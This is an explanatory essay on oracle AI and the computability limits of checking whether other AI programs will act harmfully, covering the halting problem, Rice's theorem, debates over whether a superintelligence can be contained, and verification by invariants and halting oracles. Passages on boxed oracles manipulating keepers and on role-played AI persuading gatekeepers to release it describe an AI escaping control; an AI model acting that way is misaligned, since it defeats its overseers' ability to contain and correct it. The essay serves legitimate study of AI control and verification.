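# Oracle AI and the limits of deciding what other AI programs will do

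## What is an oracle AI, and how would it judge another program?

An oracle AI is an AI system that acts on the world only by answering questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examines the idea as a possible way to use a system far more intelligent than its makers while limiting the harm it could do.

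One job for an oracle AI would be to examine other AI programs. An engineer would give it a program's code and ask a question such as "Will this program ever delete a file?" The oracle would answer yes or no before anyone ran the program. How well any adviser could do this job is partly a question for computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which problems a program can solve at all.

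The word "oracle" has an older meaning in computability theory, where the British mathematician Alan Turing introduced it in the late 1930s for an imaginary device that answers questions no program can answer. The two meanings are easy to confuse because both kinds of oracle answer questions. Unlike an oracle AI, which is software, Turing's oracle is a mathematical assumption that nobody could build.

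### An AI that only answers questions

In the 2012 definition, an oracle AI "does not act in the world except by answering questions". A shorter companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, describes a system in a sealed box, without physical manipulators, which exchanges text messages with people and does nothing else. In a stricter version the only possible outputs are "yes", "no" and "undetermined". The point of so narrow a channel is to slow down manipulation, since a system limited to three answers would need far longer to talk its keepers into releasing it. (Slowing it down is all the paper hopes for. An oracle can still do damage through the content of its answers.)

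The companion paper also argues that a safe oracle should be easier to specify than a safe autonomous AI. Libertarians, communists and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to share their values, but they could all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately.

That agreement holds only for some questions. The LessWrong wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with the name. It separates advisors, which answer "what ought we to do?", from question-answerers and from predictors, which estimate the probabilities of future data. A safe advisor would need to fully understand human values, and anyone who could give it that understanding could build a friendly AI directly. Whether a program will delete a file is a question of fact, so the answer doesn't depend on anyone's values.

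The idea that one AI might vouch for another predates the 2012 paper. In *Chaining God*, Armstrong (2008) summarised a manuscript from the previous year that proposed a chain of AI systems, each more capable than the one before. Humans cannot tell whether a vastly superior intelligence deserves trust, but they may be able to tell with a system near their own level. That system would check the next one, and so on up the chain. According to Alignment Forum's *AGI Chaining*, if any system reports that it or another is untrustworthy, the operators collect diagnostic information and start again from scratch; if a link breaks without anyone noticing, "we're probably doomed". The method is also slow, because each system may surpass its predecessor only as far as the predecessor can still understand it. In a seminar abstract, Armstrong said the method replaces the hard problem of friendliness with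 the "somewhat easier problem of trust", but every link still depends on one program judging another correctly.

### The clerk program

For example, an oracle AI might be asked to judge a *clerk program* in an imaginary office. The program reads a request, computes, and then either sends a reply or deletes a file, which is forbidden. The computation may be short or take years. On some requests it may never end, in which case the clerk neither replies nor deletes anything.

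The oracle receives the text of a program, an input, and a question about how the program behaves on that input. It must answer yes or no. For the clerk, the input is a particular request and the question is "Will the clerk ever delete a file?" An inspector may also want to ask about all possible requests at once.

By contrast, a tester who runs the clerk on a thousand requests learns only what it does on those thousand, out of an unlimited number of possible requests. The tester must also stop watching at some point, and a clerk that has run for an hour without deleting anything may delete a file in the second hour. Worse, testing a dangerous program means running it. A correct verdict based on the program's text alone would arrive before the first run and would hold for untested inputs, however long the clerk ran.

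### Programs as text

Proving that no program can do a task requires an exact definition of a program. Turing (1936) gave one in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*. A Turing machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. At each step, the machine reads one square. A fixed table then determines, from the current state and the symbol read, what the machine writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. The table is the program, and the tape's initial contents are the input.

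Turing's first example is a machine with four states that prints 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on for ever. He showed how to write any machine's table of instructions as a string of letters and then turn the letters into digits. The four-state machine becomes the number 31332531173113353111731113322531111731111335317. This coding lets one program take another as input. Turing also described a *universal machine*, which reads the description of any other machine and carries out its computation. An ordinary computer does much the same when it loads and runs software. An AI model can also be written as text, made up of its code and the long list of numbers that training produced.

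Turing machines have unlimited tape and time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* explains that this makes negative results very strong, since if no Turing machine can solve a problem, no computer that anyone could build can solve it either. Positive results are weaker, because a problem that is computable in theory may still need more memory than all the atoms in the universe could provide.

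### Decidable and semi-decidable questions

A family of yes-or-no questions is *decidable* if one program answers every question in the family correctly in finite time. The lecture notes *Computability theory* define this for sets of natural numbers, which also covers questions about programs because Turing's coding gives every program a number. A set X of natural numbers is decidable if some program outputs 1 for every number in X and 0 for every number outside it. A family is *semi-decidable* if some program confirms every true "yes" in finite time, though it may run for ever when the answer is "no".

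Whether the clerk will delete a file on a given request is a semi-decidable question. If it will, a simulation of the clerk reaches the deletion after finitely many steps. Whether *some* request leads to a deletion is also semi-decidable. One can simulate one step on the first request, then two steps on each of the first two requests, then three steps on each of the first three, and so on. If any request leads to a deletion, this procedure eventually reaches it.

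Simulating a program cannot always establish that the answer is "no". It can when the clerk sends its reply and stops. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, point out that repeating loops are also easy to catch, since a machine that returns to exactly the same configuration will go round again for ever. But no general method can recognise every computation that runs for ever without repeating itself. Suppose that a request is a number, and that the clerk searches upwards from it for twin primes (two primes that differ by 2) and deletes a file when it finds a pair. If there is no such pair, the clerk tries larger and larger numbers for ever, and the simulation never shows that the search will fail.

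### The program that does the opposite

A person can often read a program and see what it will do, without running it and waiting for the result. The question is whether one method could work for every program.

The classic case is the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether any given program will ever stop on any given input. No program can do this for every program and input. The standard proof is to assume that one can, then use it to build another program that it must judge wrongly.

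1. Suppose that a program H decides halting. Given the text of any program p and any input x, H finishes in finite time. It returns "yes" if p stops on x and "no" if p runs for ever on x.
2. Build a new program q that contains H. The input to q is the text of some program p, and q begins by running H on the question "Does p stop when its input is its own text?"
3. If H returns "yes", q goes into an endless loop. If H returns "no", q stops at once.
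4. Now run q on the text of q. If H returns "yes", then q loops for ever and the "yes" was wrong. If H returns "no", then q stops and the "no" was wrong.

H must return one of the two answers, and both are wrong, so no such H exists. A program can take its own text as input. For example, a word-counting program can count the words in its own source code.

The same argument works for deletion. Suppose that a checker could decide, for every program and input, whether the program will ever delete a file. A contrary clerk could contain that checker. When the clerk receives the text of a program, it uses the checker to find out whether that program ever deletes a file when given its own text as input. If the answer is yes, the clerk sends a harmless reply and stops. If the answer is no, it deletes a file. When the clerk is given its own text, it therefore deletes a file exactly when the checker's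 answer is no, so the checker is wrong. Hamkins and Nenu give this argument for the "printing problem", which asks whether a program will ever print a certain symbol. The version here replaces printing with deletion.

Deciding whether a program will delete a file is almost the same problem as deciding whether it will halt. A *reduction* shows this by turning every instance of one problem into an instance of the other, so that a solution to the second would also solve the first. Given any program and input, we can write a clerk that ignores its request, simulates the program on that input, and deletes a real file if the simulation ever stops. This clerk deletes a file if and only if the original program halts, so a perfect deletion checker would solve the halting problem. Conversely, we can alter any clerk so that it stops when it would have deleted a file and loops forever where it would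 otherwise have stopped. The altered clerk halts only if the original deletes a file, so a halting checker would solve the deletion problem. Rice's theorem extends the result from deletion to nearly every question about what a program computes.

The proof reaches the same contradiction whether H is a short script or a superintelligent oracle AI. It requires that H is a program that always finishes with a yes or a no and never errs. The third answer in the companion paper's box, "undetermined", therefore has a use beyond security. A checker that may return it can be right every time it answers yes or no, and its value then depends on how often it gives one of those answers.

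Many accounts, including the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity*, credit the halting theorem to Turing's 1936 paper, but Hamkins and Nenu did not find it there. Turing meant his machines to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and the word "halt" does not appear in the paper. Stephen Kleene published the self-referential argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. Turing did prove the printing problem undecidable, with a longer argument, and partly for this reason Hamkins and Nenu think it is fair to give him qualified credit.

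### Turing's oracle

In 1965 the computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a very short version of the halting proof as a letter to *The Computer Journal*. Strachey wrote T for the function that is true of programs that terminate and false of those that do not, and concluded that T cannot exist. H.G. ApSimon objected that T exists by definition, because every program either terminates or does not. E.G. Daylight, who recounts the exchange, sides with ApSimon because the contradiction rules out only a program that computes T. Every halting question therefore has a correct answer, even though no program can answer them all, and one can imagine a device that does.

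Turing (1938) had already imagined something similar in *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, published in 1939. Turing assumed a source of correct answers to a certain class of problems about numbers, "a kind of oracle as it were", and said nothing about its nature except that it "cannot be a machine". An *o-machine* is a Turing machine with access to this oracle. It follows its table as usual until it enters one special state. The oracle then determines in a single step whether the formula marked on the tape has a certain property, a question that no computation could settle, and the machine moves to one of two further states depending on the answer.

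Turing's 1939 oracle is stronger than a *halting oracle*, an imagined device that always correctly answers whether an ordinary program will stop. Turing's oracle answers questions of the form "for every number x, is there a number y such that the pair passes a certain mechanical check?" Turing noted that Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis, both open at the time, can take this form. So can the question of whether a machine prints digits for ever, since that means that for every number n, there is a step by which it has printed n digits. The halting problem has a simpler form, whether there is a step at which the program stops, but no program can solve it in every case.

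A halting oracle is defined only by its correct answers, so it has no motives and makes no mistakes. An oracle AI is a program, so the halting proof applies to it, and it also has whatever faults its training left in it.

### Judging a program, judging an action, finding a safe program

The proof concerns an oracle AI that must take any finished program and predict everything it will ever do. Other ways of keeping an AI clerk from deleting files are less demanding.

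A guard could judge single actions while the clerk runs, comparing each command with a rule and then allowing or blocking it. If the rule forbids all deletions, the guard only has to recognise a delete command and doesn't need to predict what the clerk will do later. It does need to predict if the rule is about consequences, for example if the clerk may send any reply except one that will cause another program to delete a file.

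A designer who wants a safe clerk can choose what to build. If the clerk's code contains no delete command and no means of running other code, it will never delete a file, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. Undecidability rules out a checker that is right about every program, but the designer needs only one useful program whose good behaviour someone can prove, and can discard programs that resist analysis. An overseer that receives programs from other people can likewise reject whatever it fails to verify, but some of the rejected programs will have been harmless.

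## Can one program decide whether every other program is safe?

No program can predict, for every clerk and every request, whether the clerk will delete a file. Henry Gordon Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that nearly all other questions about a clerk's behaviour are undecidable too, including whether it replies "received" to every request and whether a new clerk always gives the same replies as the old one.

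### Rice's theorem

Every program computes a function. The function's value on an input is the program's output if the program stops, and is undefined if the program runs forever. Programs with very different code can compute the same function. A property of programs is *semantic* if it depends only on the function computed, so two programs that compute the same function either both have the property or both lack it. A property is *non-trivial* if at least one program has it and at least one lacks it.

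Rice's theorem is that every non-trivial semantic property is undecidable.

The usual proof is a reduction from the halting problem. Take the property of replying "received" to every request.

1. Suppose that a checker C decides this property.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program N that, whatever request arrives, first runs T on I, throws away the result, and then replies "received".
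3. If T stops on I, then N replies "received" to every request and has the property. If T runs for ever on I, then N never replies to anything and lacks the property.
4. Run C on the text of N. A "yes" means that T stops on I and a "no" means that it doesn't, so C would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

Nobody ever has to run N. Writing out its text is quick, even if T would run for ever.

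The general proof replaces "reply 'received'" with the behaviour of some other program. Suppose first that a silent program, which never replies to anything, lacks the property. Because the property is non-trivial, some program G has it. Let N run T on I and then behave exactly like G. If T stops, N computes the same function as G and has the property. If T runs for ever, N computes the same function as the silent program and lacks it. If the silent program has the property instead, let G be a program that lacks it, so that N has the property exactly when T runs for ever. Either way, a checker for the property would solve the halting problem.

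Rice also showed that the result still holds if the checker only has to be right about programs that answer every input. He took the theorem to mean that no general method can extract any information about what a program computes from the program itself. But he added that "there will exist special methods for particular functions", and much of the later argument about AI depends on this qualification.

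### What a checker can still decide

The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine has at most 100 states, which can be settled by counting. This property isn't semantic, since a machine with 90 states and a machine with 200 may compute the same function. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this exception is of little use for alignment, because safety concerns what a system does, not its source code. That seems too quick, because a fact about the text can guarantee a fact about behaviour, as in the example of the clerk without a delete command.

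Behaviour within a fixed number of steps is also decidable. The checker can simulate a clerk's first thousand steps on a given request to check whether it deletes a file. It can also do this for all requests, because a Turing machine reads one square per step. In a thousand steps it can read at most the first thousand symbols of its request, and there are only finitely many possible combinations of those symbols.

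Finally, the theorem rules out only checkers that always finish. Deletion is still semi-decidable, meaning that a program can simulate any clerk and report a deletion if one occurs. No program can confirm every clerk that never deletes anything. If one could, running it alongside the simulation until either gave an answer would decide the question, which the theorem rules out. Pérez-Acle (2026) found in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* that some other rules are even harder to check. If every request must eventually get an answer, no program can confirm all the clerks that obey the rule, and none can confirm all those that break it. A clerk that has answered a thousand requests may not answer the next, and a request that has waited a year may still be answered.

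### The harming problem

In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply computability theory to an AI far more intelligent than any human. They assume that harm has a precise definition, and they split containment into two functions. Harm(R, D) takes a program R and its input D, which may be as complex as the state of the world, and returns TRUE if running R on D will harm humans and FALSE otherwise. Control(R, D) blocks the run if Harm returns TRUE and allows it otherwise.

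The proof that no program can compute Harm uses a program called HaltHarm, which takes as input a Turing machine T and an input I for T. HaltHarm first runs T on I. If that run finishes, HaltHarm calls HarmHumans(), an explicit procedure that harms humans and takes a finite time. Running T is harmless in itself because T is cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm therefore harms humans if and only if T stops on I. Anyone who could compute Harm(HaltHarm, (T, I)) for every T and I could solve the halting problem, so the harming problem is undecidable.

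In the imaginary office, HaltHarm is much like the clerk in the reduction of halting to deletion, except that the program it simulates comes with each request, along with an input, instead of being built in. The clerk runs the program on that input in a sealed simulation, where the program's commands cannot touch real files. If the simulation finishes, the clerk deletes a real file.

So far the result is about arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues connect it to superintelligence with what they call Assumption 2. It has two parts:

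- A superintelligent program must be able to simulate a universal Turing machine, and the inputs it may meet include everything that such a machine can run.
- The language in which the program is written contains at least one operation that harms humans in a finite time.

They conclude that the containment problem is incomputable. In practice, they write, the best one can hope for is an arbitrarily small but positive error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. They reject checking only restricted kinds of program as a way around this, because they expect people to want superintelligent help with epidemics, poverty and climate change, and think such problems require unrestricted programs. The Max Planck Society publicized the conclusion in a press release titled *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*.

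### Does it follow that nobody can contain a superintelligence?

The theorem is sound, but the paper's title is a much larger claim. Part of the difference comes from the definition of Control, which must block every harmful run and allow every harmless one. A controller that blocks every run prevents all harm, and it fails as "containment" only because it blocks the harmless runs too. A controller that always finishes and blocks only the runs it cannot verify as harmless must still make some errors, but they could all be false alarms.

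Undecidability can only arise for an infinite family of questions, so a proof that no program can judge every other program doesn't show that any particular program is impossible to judge. For a single clerk and a single request, either the clerk will delete a file or it won't. A one-line program that prints "yes" or one that prints "no" must therefore give the right answer, though we may not know which. Pérez-Acle's example resembles the clerk that searches for twin primes, but it looks for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when he wrote in November 2026. A proof of the conjecture would settle this case, and the halting theorem doesn't rule out such a proof. A superintelligence would also be one program, or at most a few. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) raises the same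 objection, that Alfonseca and colleagues prove their result "but only for arbitrary programs".

Sevilla and Burden developed this objection in *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), written for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. They accept the theorem but point out that engineers are interested in particular programs, and reason successfully every day about what those programs will do. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is perfectly predictable. Researchers have also proved much larger programs correct, including an operating system. Sevilla and Burden compare the situation with mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof.

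One of their co-authors made the point more bluntly in a forum discussion, *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*. The original poster had argued that one AI could not learn how another makes decisions by reading its source code, because the question is undecidable by Rice's theorem. The co-author replied that this reasoning "proves too much", because it would imply that nobody can show anything about any program.

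A proof that a program is safe can do without simulation, although Alfonseca and colleagues write that a solution to the harming problem must simulate the program under examination. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, describe the usual alternative, which is to find an *invariant*. This is a condition that is true when the program starts, stays true after every step, and rules out the forbidden action. For example, suppose a program runs for ever, with a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by 2 at every step. The program will delete a file if the counter is ever odd. No simulation can reach the end of this run, but we can still prove that the counter is always even, because it starts even and adding 2 to an even number gives an even number. The program therefore never deletes a file.

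Kang and Kim note that the search for an invariant may fail, and that there is no rule for when to give up. They also note that in any fixed consistent system of mathematics strong enough for the purpose, some safe programs have no proof of safety. They therefore recommend building a system so that its safety has a proof before deployment, rather than looking for a proof after it is built.

### One program with endless inputs

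The problem can be undecidable even for one particular program, which is a good reply to the claim that engineers only study particular programs. In the proof by Alfonseca and colleagues, the program R is always HaltHarm, and only its input changes. Our office clerk is also a single program, short enough for an engineer to read in a minute. Yet no program can correctly sort all its possible requests into those that lead to a deletion and those that don't. Choosing one program still leaves infinitely many cases to decide, because there are infinitely many possible requests.

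Sevilla and Burden anticipate this in their CSER reply. The argument by Alfonseca and colleagues requires an AI that runs arbitrary programs as subroutines, and Sevilla and Burden argue that engineers could build an AI that does not. Its tasks would not be arbitrary, so it would have little reason to run arbitrary code. Similarly, Turing observed that a person with pencil and paper can carry out the steps of any program, but people don't pick programs at random and execute them.

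Language models with access to tools already write programs and submit them to be run, so a ban on running unfamiliar code would make these models much less useful. But the reply is also weaker than it first appears, for two reasons.

First, the inspector may not need to sort the requests. If the question is whether *any* request could make our clerk delete a file, the answer is yes, because a request could enclose a program that stops at once. The inspector can therefore reject the clerk without solving a hard halting question. Undecidability becomes a problem only if the office insists on both keeping this clerk in service and accepting every harmless request. The office could instead accept only requests whose enclosed programs are simple enough to analyse.

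Second, the ability to run any program isn't dangerous by itself. Another clerk might also simulate whatever program a request encloses, but post the result back to the sender and have no delete command. This clerk would be universal in Turing's sense, and it would never delete a file. Even if it had a delete command that ran only on a written order from the manager, deciding whether the clerk will delete a file would still be easy, provided that no simulation could forge the order. HaltHarm is undecidable because the end of an arbitrary computation triggers the harmful act. Assumption 2 is only that the AI can simulate any machine and that its language includes a harmful operation. It doesn't connect the two in this way, and without that connection we can't conclude anything about the AI from the undecidability of HaltHarm.

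Kang and Kim state the missing conditions for their version of the theorem. At least one program must break the rule, and running any simulation first must neither break the rule nor stop that program from breaking it afterwards. An AI that runs unvetted code and acts freely on the results probably meets these conditions. A designer can try to ensure that a particular system does not meet them.

### How rare are the hard cases?

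Sevilla and Burden also say that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. Pérez-Acle has some evidence on this. He generated 2.2 million random programs of 4 to 24 instructions for a simple machine, and compared their true behaviour with the result of a test that ran each one for a limited number of steps. He excluded programs whose true behaviour his methods could not establish. About 1.6% of the programs performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones. A 64-step test missed two programs in the entire sample, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

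Random strings of instructions are a poor model of software that people write, and a worse one of trained AI systems, so these percentages don't apply to either. They do suggest that the halting problem seldom prevents a check unless someone intends it to. But someone trying to get a harmful program past a checker would make the effort that Sevilla and Burden describe.

Suppose a checker never approves an unsafe program, and approves a program only if it finds a certificate of safety, meaning evidence that a simple procedure can verify. For any such checker, Pérez-Acle shows how to write a safe program that it never approves. The program searches all possible certificates for one that would make the checker approve the program itself. If it finds one, it deletes a file, which counts as unsafe. Such a certificate cannot exist, because the checker would then have approved an unsafe program.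 So the search never ends, the program is safe, and the checker never approves it.

The clerk's text is only slightly longer than that of the procedure that verifies certificates. When Pérez-Acle built such programs against four simple checkers, each was fewer than a thousand characters longer than the checker it targeted. One could add the clerk to the approved list by hand, but the extended checker would omit another safe program, and every checker of this kind omits infinitely many. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, measures the complexity of the cases to be checked and reaches the related conclusion that any fixed checker that makes no false approvals has a level of complexity above which it cannot certify even cases that comply with the policy. As a remedy, Hasan suggests that each case come with its own proof.

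Little is lost when the checker withholds approval from a clerk that only searches for ever. A cautious checker is a problem only if it also rejects programs that people need. Pérez-Acle makes this precise by separating the programs that a gatekeeper *must* admit from those it *may* admit. The gatekeeper can do its job if some decidable set contains every program it must admit and no unsafe ones, even though the set of all safe programs is undecidable.

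### Traits that are not properties of functions

A different objection is that Rice's theorem doesn't cover the properties we care about. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, distinguishes a property of functions from a *trait*, which is any collection of Turing machines, such as those with exactly ten states. A trait is semantic if machines that compute the same function either all have it or all lack it. Fox proves that Rice's theorem holds for non-trivial semantic traits, but argues that intelligence and containment are probably not semantic.

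For containment, Fox imagines two machines that give identical outputs. One of them writes a secret on its tape while working and then erases it. Anyone watching the tape could read the secret, so we would not call this machine contained, although it computes the same function as the other. For intelligence, Fox argues that speed matters. If ChatGPT had taken a year to answer each question, people would have thought it less intelligent, however good its answers. Any non-trivial trait that sets a time limit on its machines is not semantic, because pointless loops can always slow a machine down without changing its answers. Contrary to Alfonseca and colleagues, Fox concludes that Rice's theorem alone does not show these traits to be undecidable.

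This is right about Rice's theorem, and it weakens one part of the 2021 paper. Alfonseca and colleagues use the theorem to argue that nobody can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent, and Fox has given a reason to doubt that it applies there. But their proof about harm reduces directly from the halting problem, so it holds whether or not harm is a semantic trait. Deleting a file, for example, is not a semantic trait, because two programs may give the same output for every input while only one of them deletes a file along the way. Rice's theorem, strictly stated, doesn't cover that difference, but whether an arbitrary program will delete a file is still undecidable. Kang and Kim avoid Rice's theorem for this reason and also reduce directly from the halting problem.

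The same method works on Fox's example. We can build a machine that runs T on I, using a code in which the secret cannot appear. If T halts, the machine writes down the secret and then erases it. A program that could decide whether this machine ever exposes the secret could therefore decide whether T halts on I.

Time limits don't make the question decidable either, if the limit has to hold for every request. We can show this by adapting a program that Pérez-Acle uses for a different rule. When a request of *n* symbols arrives, the clerk simulates T on I for *n* steps. If T stops within those steps, the clerk loops forever; otherwise it replies. If T never stops, every request gets a reply within a predictable time. If T does stop, the clerk never answers any sufficiently long request. So no program can decide, for every clerk, whether it always meets a reasonably generous deadline.

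Pérez-Acle also proves a general result that closes most of the gap Fox identified. Any rule that depends only on a program's observable behavior, including its forbidden actions, published values and final answers, is undecidable if some programs obey it and others break it. The proof resembles the one for Rice's theorem. It takes a program G on the opposite side of the rule from the silent program, and constructs a program that runs T on I invisibly and then does whatever G does.

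Fox expects containment to be undecidable. As evidence, he cites role-playing experiments in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, playing an AI confined to a chat window, persuaded the human gatekeeper to let him out in three games out of five. Those results are a reason to worry about gatekeepers, but they have little to do with whether a program could decide which machines are contained.

Fox's distinction does help in choosing what to require of a machine. Fox proves that combining finitely many semantic traits with "and" and "or" never produces a decidable one, unless the result is trivial. Adding a finite list of exceptions doesn't help either. For example, "replies 'received' to every request, or is one of these ten approved programs" is still undecidable. A requirement that a checker can always settle must concern how the machine works, not only what it computes. For example, a checker can always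 settle whether a clerk "contains no delete command and cannot run other code". It cannot always settle whether a clerk "never deletes a file", but every clerk that meets the first requirement also meets the second.

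## What could a halting oracle decide about an AI program?

The undecidability proofs, including the proof of Rice's theorem, all show that a perfect checker could be used to solve the halting problem. Suppose an inspector has a halting oracle, which solves that problem, and the clerk under inspection is an ordinary program without one. The inspector could determine whether any given clerk will ever delete a file, either on a particular request or on any request at all. But it still couldn't decide some questions about ordinary programs, such as whether a clerk answers every request.

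### Four questions about the clerk

The inspector might ask:

1. Will the clerk delete a file on this request?
2. Will it delete a file on any request at all?
3. Will it answer every request?
4. If the clerk runs for ever, will it delete only finitely many files?

The question about finitely many files suits a clerk that learns from correction, because its owners may forgive some early mistakes as long as the mistakes eventually stop.

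A program can always check what a clerk does at one step of its work on a given request. The four questions combine such checks differently. The clerk deletes a file on this request if *there exists* a step at which it does so. It deletes a file on some request if *there exist* a request and a step at which it does so. It answers every request if, *for every* request, *there exists* a step at which it replies. It deletes only finitely many files if *there exists* a step such that, *for every* later step, it deletes nothing.

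The *arithmetical hierarchy* ranks questions by how their "there exists" and "for every" clauses alternate. *Program Synthesis is Σ₃⁰-Complete* (Kim, 2024) builds it from checks that always finish. A question is Σ₁ (sigma-one) if it has the form "there exists a number that passes the check", and Π₁ (pi-one) if it has the form "every number passes the check". A Σ₂ question has "there exists" followed by "for every", a Π₂ question reverses the order, and higher levels add more alternations. Consecutive clauses of the same kind count as one, so "there exist a request and a step" is still Σ₁, because it means the same as "there exists a pair".

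So both questions about whether the clerk will delete a file are Σ₁, the question about answering every request is Π₂, and the question about finitely many deletions is Σ₂. For the clerk that searches for twin primes above the number in its request, "Will it delete a file on request 1,000?" is Σ₁. "Will it delete a file on every request?" is Π₂, and it amounts to asking whether there are infinitely many twin primes.

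### Questions that take one query

The oracle answers only whether a given program stops on a given input, so the inspector has to write a program that stops if and only if the clerk misbehaves.

A halting oracle can decide whether the clerk would delete a file when given a single request. We ask it whether the altered clerk from the reduction of deletion to halting would stop on that request, since the altered clerk stops only where the original would delete a file.

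One query can also cover all requests if the oracle is given a program that simulates the clerk on more and more requests for more and more steps, and stops at the first deletion. If the oracle answers that this program never stops, then no request will ever make the clerk delete a file. No ordinary checker can confirm this for every harmless clerk.

The same method works for any Σ₁ question, because a program can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until some number passes the check. Kim calls the halting problem *Σ₁-complete* because it is itself Σ₁ and every other Σ₁ question reduces to it. The same oracle can answer Π₁ questions, since "the clerk never deletes a file" is true exactly when "there exists a request and a step at which it deletes one" is false. It would also solve the harming problem of Alfonseca and colleagues, as long as a program could recognise harm when it appeared in the simulation.

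### The Riemann machine

One query to a halting oracle can settle a question as hard as the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function, which is closely related to the distribution of prime numbers, is zero only at the negative even integers and at complex numbers whose real part is 1/2. *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) presents a machine with 5,372 states that halts if and only if this hypothesis is false.

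Their machine doesn't look for misplaced zeros. It uses an equivalent statement, that for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/δ(n) − n²/2)² < 36n³

where δ(n) is a product of primes that a program can compute from n. The machine checks n = 1, then n = 2, and so on, and stops at the first n for which the inequality fails.

Turing had listed the Riemann hypothesis among the problems for his stronger oracle, which answers questions of the form "for every x, is there a y?" The inequality needs only the "for every", so a halting oracle is enough. In general, the first form found for a question gives only an upper limit on its rank, and a cleverer form may lower that limit.

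In 2016 nobody knew whether the Riemann machine would ever stop. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He found it "working with Claude", the company's language model, according to a statement quoted by Yates (2026) in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. A day later, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library certified that the proof is correct and proves the right statement. So the machine runs for ever, and a clerk that deletes a file only if the machine stops will never delete it.

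A halting oracle would have given the same verdict in one step, though without any reasons. It would also decide cases that the usual methods of mathematics can't, such as another machine Yedidia and Aaronson built, which has 7,910 states. If this machine runs for ever, then ZFC, the standard axiom system for mathematics, is free of contradictions. A theorem of Kurt Gödel implies that ZFC cannot prove its own consistency if it is consistent, so nobody can prove from its axioms that the machine runs for ever, though it presumably does.

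### Ten bits for a thousand programs

An inspector with 1,000 clerks to examine could put 1,000 queries to the oracle. In principle ten are enough.

For each clerk, the inspector writes the search program that stops only if some request leads to a deletion. Between 0 and 1,000 of these programs stop, which makes 1,001 possible counts, and ten bits can distinguish 1,024. The inspector can find the count by repeated halving. The first step is to check whether at least 501 of the programs stop, which takes a single halting query about a program that runs all 1,000 side by side and stops when 501 of them have stopped. The inspector then tests a number near the middle of the remaining range, and after ten queries only one count is left.

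Suppose the number of searches that will stop is 37. The inspector now runs all 1,000 searches together, one step of each in turn, until 37 have stopped. The other 963 will never stop, so those clerks are safe.

In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Gregory Chaitin describes a number whose binary digits list the answers to the halting problem, with a 1 in the Nth place if the Nth program stops and a 0 if it doesn't. The answers for 1,000 programs take up 1,000 digits, but most of this information is available without an oracle, because anyone who runs the programs for long enough will see which ones stop. The oracle only needs to supply the number of programs that stop. Once that many have stopped, the rest never will.

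The count has to be exactly right. If the true number is 37 and the inspector believes it is 38, the inspector waits forever. If the inspector believes it is 36, one dangerous clerk goes on the safe list.

Even with the right count, the wait may be extremely long. Yedidia and Aaronson discuss the *Busy Beaver function* BB(k), the largest number of steps that a two-symbol Turing machine with k states can take before stopping if it starts on a blank tape. With four states the maximum is 107 steps. One five-state machine stops only after 47,176,870 steps, and with six states the maximum is more than 7.4 × 10^36,534.

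No program can calculate a limit on the wait in advance. If one could, and always finished, then given a single program and the count 1, it would return a number of steps within which that program must stop if it stops at all. Running the program for that many steps would show whether it ever stops, which would solve the halting problem. The same argument shows that BB(k) grows faster than any computable function.

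The ten-query method therefore needs fewer queries but takes longer. With 1,000 queries, the inspector knows at once which clerks are dangerous. The ten-query method avoids a wait only if the count is zero. All 1,000 clerks are then safe, and the single query "Does at least one of these programs stop?" is enough to establish it.

### Guesses that are right in the end

An inspector who has neither the oracle nor the count can still run the 1,000 searches and keep a list of clerks presumed safe. Every clerk starts on the list, and the inspector crosses a clerk off if its search stops. The inspector can make at most 1,000 corrections, so the list eventually becomes correct and stays correct. But the inspector never learns that this has happened, unless every clerk turns out to be dangerous.

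*Shoenfield's limit lemma* extends this idea to everything that a halting oracle can decide. A *guesser* is an ordinary program that takes a question and a time t, always finishes, and returns "yes" or "no". As t grows, its guess about any one question changes only finitely many times and ends up correct. According to the lemma, a program with a halting oracle can decide a family of questions if and only if the family has a guesser.

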